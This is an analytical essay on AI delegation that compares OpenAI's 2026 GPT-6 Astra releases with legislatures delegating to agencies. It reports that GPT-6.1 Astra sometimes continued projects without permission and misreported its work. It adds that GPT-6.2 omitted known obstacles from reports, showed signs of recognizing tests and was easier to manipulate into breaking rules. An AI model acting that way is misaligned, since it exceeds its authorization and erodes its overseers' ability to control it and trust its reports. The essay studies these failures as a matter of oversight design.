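OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with different limits for different tasks and users, after concluding that it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of security capability in its own risk framework. Ordinary users received a capable general assistant, but OpenAI initially restricted advanced security work to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported, and planned to extend access to defenders through a program called Daybreak. According to The Next Web (2026), the public version refuses to write working demonstrations of security flaws, while vetted security teams would get a version that refuses fewer legitimate requests.

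This release resembles the ally principle's claim about discretion, because OpenAI delegated to the model but limited what it could do. Unlike the legislature in the basic model, OpenAI did not base the limits on the agent's bias alone. Astra has the same aims whether it is drafting a spreadsheet or searching for security flaws, but a mistake or abuse can do far more harm in the security work. The principle more closely describes how OpenAI treats users. OpenAI gives users it trusts more freedom and applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky.

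Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and on telling users what work it had done. The model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission. Mint reports that it had also become less prone to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions.

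OpenAI's decision to hold back a more persistent but less aligned successor, while customers kept GPT-6 Astra, resembles the claim about appointments. On the earlier calculations, a principal should sometimes accept more bias in return for more ability. But the successor exceeded its scope and misreported its work, and these failings differ from ordinary bias. The first undermines the assumption that limits hold, and the second makes bias harder to discover. Without reliable limits and reports, OpenAI could not simply have released the successor with a tighter cap, as the legislature would for a more biased expert.

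OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after it shelved GPT-6.1. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it had by then resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. However, the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and it showed more signs of recognizing tests.

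The new model also got less freedom in security work. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, it succeeded in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default limits and acknowledged that the model was less useful than its predecessor even for permitted security tasks (Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026)). In the basic delegation model, a more expert agent with the same bias would never get a lower cap. One explanation for the tighter limits is reach, since greater skill made the same misalignment more dangerous. Another is misuse, since early versions of the model were also easier to manipulate into breaking their rules.

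### Widening freedom as evidence comes in

The case for treating AI systems like agencies rests on granting discretion task by task. A developer can let a system sort documents or test software without first establishing that it is aligned in general. The developer can start with narrow permissions, check the results and extend the permissions where the system does well. Limits also protect people who overestimate the system's alignment, as the cap did in the example with a bias of 8. AI developers also have some advantages over legislatures, since they can test the same agent on thousands of decisions before delegating any real ones and retrain it if they dislike the results.

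A developer may also be able to set tighter limits on an AI system than a legislature can set on an agency. In some models, the legislature gives an agency extra freedom because the agency would otherwise have no reason to acquire expertise. An AI system acquires most of its expertise in training, regardless of how much freedom it later receives, so a developer does not need to offer freedom as a reward.

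Herrmann and colleagues describe how a principal could learn from repeated delegation. Alice would sometimes decide for herself and sometimes let Bob decide, gradually favoring whichever option had produced higher payoffs. In their simulations, a standard algorithm for such problems usually settled on the right choice, as long as payoffs did not vary too much. But learning can be slow even in simple cases. With the box that holds −5, 3 or 8, Alice would have to open about 1,800 boxes herself and delegate another 1,800 before an aligned Bob's advantage of 0.33 was twice its standard error. To tell that the distorted Bob did worse than she did, she would need about 27,000 of each.

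Trial and error is feasible for sorting documents, where each mistake does little harm. As Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge, it is less useful when the stakes are high. A developer cannot repeatedly give a model access to a power grid to find out whether the model would misuse it. The developer has to rely on simulations, which the model may distinguish from real use, or on the model's record in safer tasks, where it had fewer options and less opportunity to do harm.

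A model's good record also goes out of date quickly. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 followed one another within three months, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6.1 was worse than its predecessor at staying within scope. A company that had given GPT-6 Astra wider permissions because it behaved well would have had little reason to extend them to the next version. Agencies also change when an election brings in new leaders, but those leaders do not usually have abilities that the old statute never anticipated. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats growing capability as a reason to strengthen safeguards throughout training, before anyone delegates real work to the model.

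The comparison with agencies therefore works best when the limits on an AI system don't depend on its own restraint. A company can withhold a password, or run the system on a computer with no connection to anything important. The company then needs to know little about the system's aims, as when a principal sets a firm cap on a very biased agent. But if the system can get around such barriers, the company is relying on the system's alignment, including in tasks where nobody has tested it.
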